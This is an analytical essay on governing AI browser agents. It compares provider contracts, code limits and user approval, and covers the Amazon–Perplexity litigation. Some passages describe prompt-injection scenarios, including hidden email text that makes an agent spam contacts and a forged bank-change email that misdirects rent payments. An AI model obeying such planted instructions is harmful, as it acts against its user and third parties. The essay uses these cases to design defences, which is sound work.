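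Changes to contracts are easier to track than changes to built-in limits, at least at OpenAI. The company published its latest contract changes on 21 October 2026, a month before they took effect, and its changelog goes back to 2021. It gave much less warning when it loosened limits on the cloud browser. Anthropic's policy page does not show when the current version took effect, but *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, gives the date as 12 November 2026.

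However, announcing a new rule doesn't enforce it. OpenAI can ban an activity from a certain date, but a user who ignores the ban will notice no difference until OpenAI detects the violation or changes the product.

Contracts also make it easier to treat customers differently. OpenAI may let a particular partner do something its policies otherwise forbid, under written conditions. Security researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards in their field. Anthropic relaxes a built-in limit for approved applicants because it knows who they are and what they have agreed to.

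Contracts are weak when violations are hard to detect. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company revokes access when it detects that someone may be using its tools to plan violence. A request to plan violence may be recognisable from its wording, but a fraudulent refund claim can be harder to detect because it can consist entirely of ordinary words on an ordinary form.

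### When the user has done nothing wrong

One argument against relying on contracts is that they bind the user, so they can't deter an agent following an attacker's instructions. Suppose a user asks Claude to tidy an inbox, and text hidden in one message makes it send spam to everyone in the address book. The attacker may have no Anthropic account to lose. The user never chose to send spam, so the threat of a penalty could not have prevented it.

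The argument is right about deterrence, but the victim may have breached Anthropic's policy, read literally. The policy bans spam, and Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents' actions comply with it, including actions taken through a browser. Anthropic would presumably not want to suspend an obvious victim, but it may have trouble telling one from a spammer who claims to be one.

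Responsibility clauses could still reduce the harm by giving users a reason to be careful. Someone who expects to pay for the agent's mistakes may set up a separate browser profile or switch to manual approval. This effect is probably small, since many people won't read the clause and nobody can guard against text they can't see. The provider trains the model and chooses the default settings, so it can do far more than users to prevent injections. Leaving the losses with users also gives the provider less financial reason to prevent them, although the provider still has a reputation to protect.

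Protection against prompt injection therefore has to come almost entirely from built-in limits. They stop the spam whether the instruction comes from the user or a stranger, and nobody has to identify the attacker first.

### When only the purpose is wrong

Site lists have a different problem: they take no account of the user's purpose. Suppose two people ask an agent to claim compensation for a delayed flight. One was on the plane, and the other is using a booking reference found in a stranger's photograph. Both use the same form on the airline's website, so a site list can only block both claims or allow both.

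This argument works against lists but is weaker against other built-in limits. A trained model should refuse if the user admits that the booking belongs to someone else. A reviewing model might detect that the passenger's name doesn't match the user's, although people often make claims for relatives. Neither model is much use against someone who lies consistently, because both have only the user's account of the facts.

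When a claim is submitted, the provider knows no more than the model does. The contract's advantage is that the provider can apply it later and close the account, when the airline complains or the same account has submitted 80 claims for 80 passengers. Anthropic also forbids banned users from returning through a different account. By the time the provider closes an account, the airline may already have paid, and if the claims are few and nobody complains, the provider will probably never find out about them.

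A contract can also cover conduct that the product's designers did not foresee. OpenAI's ban on fraud applies to this trick with booking references whether or not OpenAI predicted it.

### Using both against the same harm

OpenAI used both built-in limits and contract terms for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it kept the agent away from certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities that its usage policies prohibit. It also forbade users to bypass its protective measures, including rate limits.

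Suppose the list of blocked sites included an online casino. The block would stop the agent whether a user asked it to place a bet there or hidden text sent it there. If the casino opened at a new address that OpenAI hadn't listed, the block would fail, but a user who bet there would still break the rule against gambling.

A block also makes it easier to judge what the user intended. Someone may reach a blocked casino by following the wrong link, and Anthropic says that running into one of its own safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation. A user who then tries three other addresses for the same casino is much less likely to have an innocent explanation, and the contract gives the provider grounds to act on those attempts.

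Bans on circumvention make auditing harder, since testing a limit can look much like trying to get round it. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic requires prior authorisation for intentionally bypassing its guardrails, and gives prompt injection as an example. An auditor who asks Claude to buy a book, to see whether it refuses, is probably just using the product. Planting hidden instructions on a test page is closer to what the policies forbid, even if the auditor owns the page and every account involved, so the auditor should get written permission first. Requiring permission gives the provider some say over who tests its limits, which is a reason to treat a lack of published failures with caution.

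### Agents that customers build on the same models

Other companies can build browser agents on the providers' models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. These developers get the model but not the provider's finished product, so they have to supply the site rules, confirmation prompts, protected sign-in and any reviewing model themselves.

The model's training carries over, but some of its effect depends on the developer's written instructions. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer unauthorised transactions when it had a written confirmation policy. A developer who leaves out the policy may lose that protection.

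OpenAI's Terms of Use cover individuals and its Business Terms cover the API, but its usage policies apply to both. Anthropic applies its policy to developers and to the people who use their products. If some of a developer's customers send spam, Anthropic may restrict the developer's access, which could disable the agent for every customer. That risk gives the developer a stronger reason to build good limits than an individual user has for being careful.

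Suppose a letting agency builds an agent that reads rental applications and rejects unsuitable tenants through a property website. Anthropic requires that a qualified person "meaningfully review" each rejection before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The agency must also tell the applicant that it used AI. OpenAI also requires human review for high-stakes actions in housing.

The agency could technically comply with these rules by adding an "Approve" button, but its employee might approve applications without reading them. Few of the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic probably couldn't tell from the agency's use of the API whether anyone had reviewed an application properly.

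If a developer connects Claude to equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires the equipment or a separate controller to enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed and temperature, independently of the model's output. Anthropic has no equivalent rule for shopping agents, but a developer could apply the same principle with ordinary code that refuses any order above a fixed amount.

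An agent that a customer builds can be at least as safe as an AI provider's own. A company that uses an agent only to reorder printer ink can restrict it to two suppliers, ten products and £200 a month. OpenAI could not impose such narrow limits on every user of ChatGPT.

### The terms of the websites visited

A website's terms are a separate contract between its owner and the user, and they may prohibit agents. Anthropic makes users of Claude in Chrome responsible for respecting websites' terms, "including any restrictions on automated access". Someone who sends Claude to compare prices at 20 shops would have 20 sets of terms to read. Anthropic's safety page describes no feature that checks them for the user.

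Amazon has tried to enforce its own restrictions in court against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string (a label that software sends with its requests) that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from acting for customers on Amazon.com.

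The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The CFAA applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one gaining access, with the Assistant's help. It noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

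According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and noted that Amazon's broader interpretation could expose individual users to criminal liability.

The ruling may not protect every kind of agent equally. Claude in Chrome and Gemini's auto browse work through the user's own browser, much as Comet does. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, which contacts the website directly. Cooley warns of greater legal risk for agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay. In OpenAI's favour, the cloud browser signs its requests, so a website can recognise and refuse it, whereas Amazon complained that Perplexity's agent did not identify itself.

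On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer for FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling was preliminary and covered only the anti-hacking laws, so Amazon could still pursue other claims. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

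The amended case has had mixed results so far. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge indicated at a November hearing that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. Such a claim presumably wouldn't require the court to treat a customer's visit as Perplexity's. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had removed parts of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Perhaps the Assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices. It remains open whether a website can use its terms against the company that makes an agent.

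In September, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and told shoppers that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself and that Muse appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that the Conditions of Use bind the shopper, not Meta. Amazon could in theory enforce them against shoppers, but it has an obvious commercial reason not to.

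A website can also use a file called robots.txt to list what automated visitors may fetch. On 22 September, Amazon's file listed 99 agents that were not allowed anywhere on the site, including GoogleAgent-Shopping. Muse was not among them because Meta has published no agent name for it, and software can ignore a robots.txt file anyway. A website's terms are very hard to enforce if the website has no way to recognise the agent.

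### Assigning a risk to code, approval or contract

A designer can decide where a limit belongs by working through five questions.

1. Who would cause the harm? A contract will do little to prevent a mistake or an injection, and a confirmation prompt will do little to stop a user who wants the harmful result.
2. Can ordinary software recognise the action before it runs, from facts such as the address, the recipient, the amount or the number of repetitions? If so, put the limit in code, unless it would block too much legitimate work.
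3. If software can't recognise the problem, would the user notice it in a short prompt? If so, require approval.
4. Does the harm depend on purpose, consent or facts that will emerge later? If so, put the rule in the contract, and decide how to detect a breach and which penalty would matter to the person who commits it.
5. How much damage could follow if the chosen limit failed? If the answer is a lot, add a limit of another kind.

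Training and reviewing models can support any of these choices, but they fail too often to be the only protection against a serious loss.

If a tenant wants an agent to pay £900 in rent each month, the agent might pay the wrong person or be deceived by a forged email saying that the landlord has changed banks. Contracts don't prevent either problem. Software can check the account number and the amount, so the code should permit payments only to the landlord's saved account, up to £900 a month. The agent must not be able to change the saved account, because the forged email could lead it to do that before paying. The tenant should also approve each payment, because the code can't detect whether they have already paid this month's rent by hand. The contract deals with users who want to move stolen money.

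These limits suit an agent that makes one known payment. A general browser agent starts with no list of known payees, so banning transfers or leaving them to the user is safer.

With bulk fake reviews, the user wants the harm. Suppose a restaurant owner pays someone to post 200 invented reviews. Asking the person posting them for confirmation would achieve nothing, and blocking review sites would also stop honest customers. The model should refuse an open request for 200 false reviews, but the user can ask for one at a time and claim that each is real. The main rule therefore belongs in the contract, and Anthropic explicitly bans fake reviews.

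The penalty is weak alone. If replacing a closed account costs the reviewer £100, they come out £400 ahead even if the provider always catches them after the last review. A limit in code of three reviews a day would hardly affect honest customers, but it would stretch the work over 67 days. If the provider noticed the pattern after ten days, the reviewer would have posted only 30 reviews, worth £75 at £2.50 each, which is less than the cost of the account. Restrictions on creating accounts also help, since a convincing campaign needs many accounts. Anthropic forbids using agents to create multiple accounts to evade detection, and Gemini may ask the user to take over when a site requires a new account.

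Whether scraping, or copying large amounts of data from a website, is acceptable depends on purpose, permission and scale. Someone looking for a flat may want an agent to copy 20 rental listings into a spreadsheet, while a business might want all 200,000 to build a rival website. Software can count the listings but can't determine what they are for. With one listing per page, a limit of 500 pages a day wouldn't affect the person looking for a flat, but the business would need 400 days to copy everything. The code should also make the agent identify itself and stop when the website refuses it. Anthropic already prohibits Claude in Chrome from getting past captchas.

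Asking users for approval can help a little here, because some won't know that a site forbids automated copying. Before any large collection, the agent could state the number of pages and link to the site's terms. The contract has to cover users who know the rules and continue anyway, and uses that are harmful at any scale, such as compiling a file on a private individual to harass them.

Providers have their own legal reasons to limit scraping. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in December a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims against Oxylabs, a company accused of scraping its data. It was not enough that Oxylabs also offers its service for legitimate purposes. Oxylabs' business differs from that of a browser agent's maker, and the judge has only allowed the case to continue. Still, a provider would be unwise to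 assume that its agent's many lawful uses will protect it. A daily page limit reduces the legal risk, and users who have the website's written permission could ask the provider for a higher limit.
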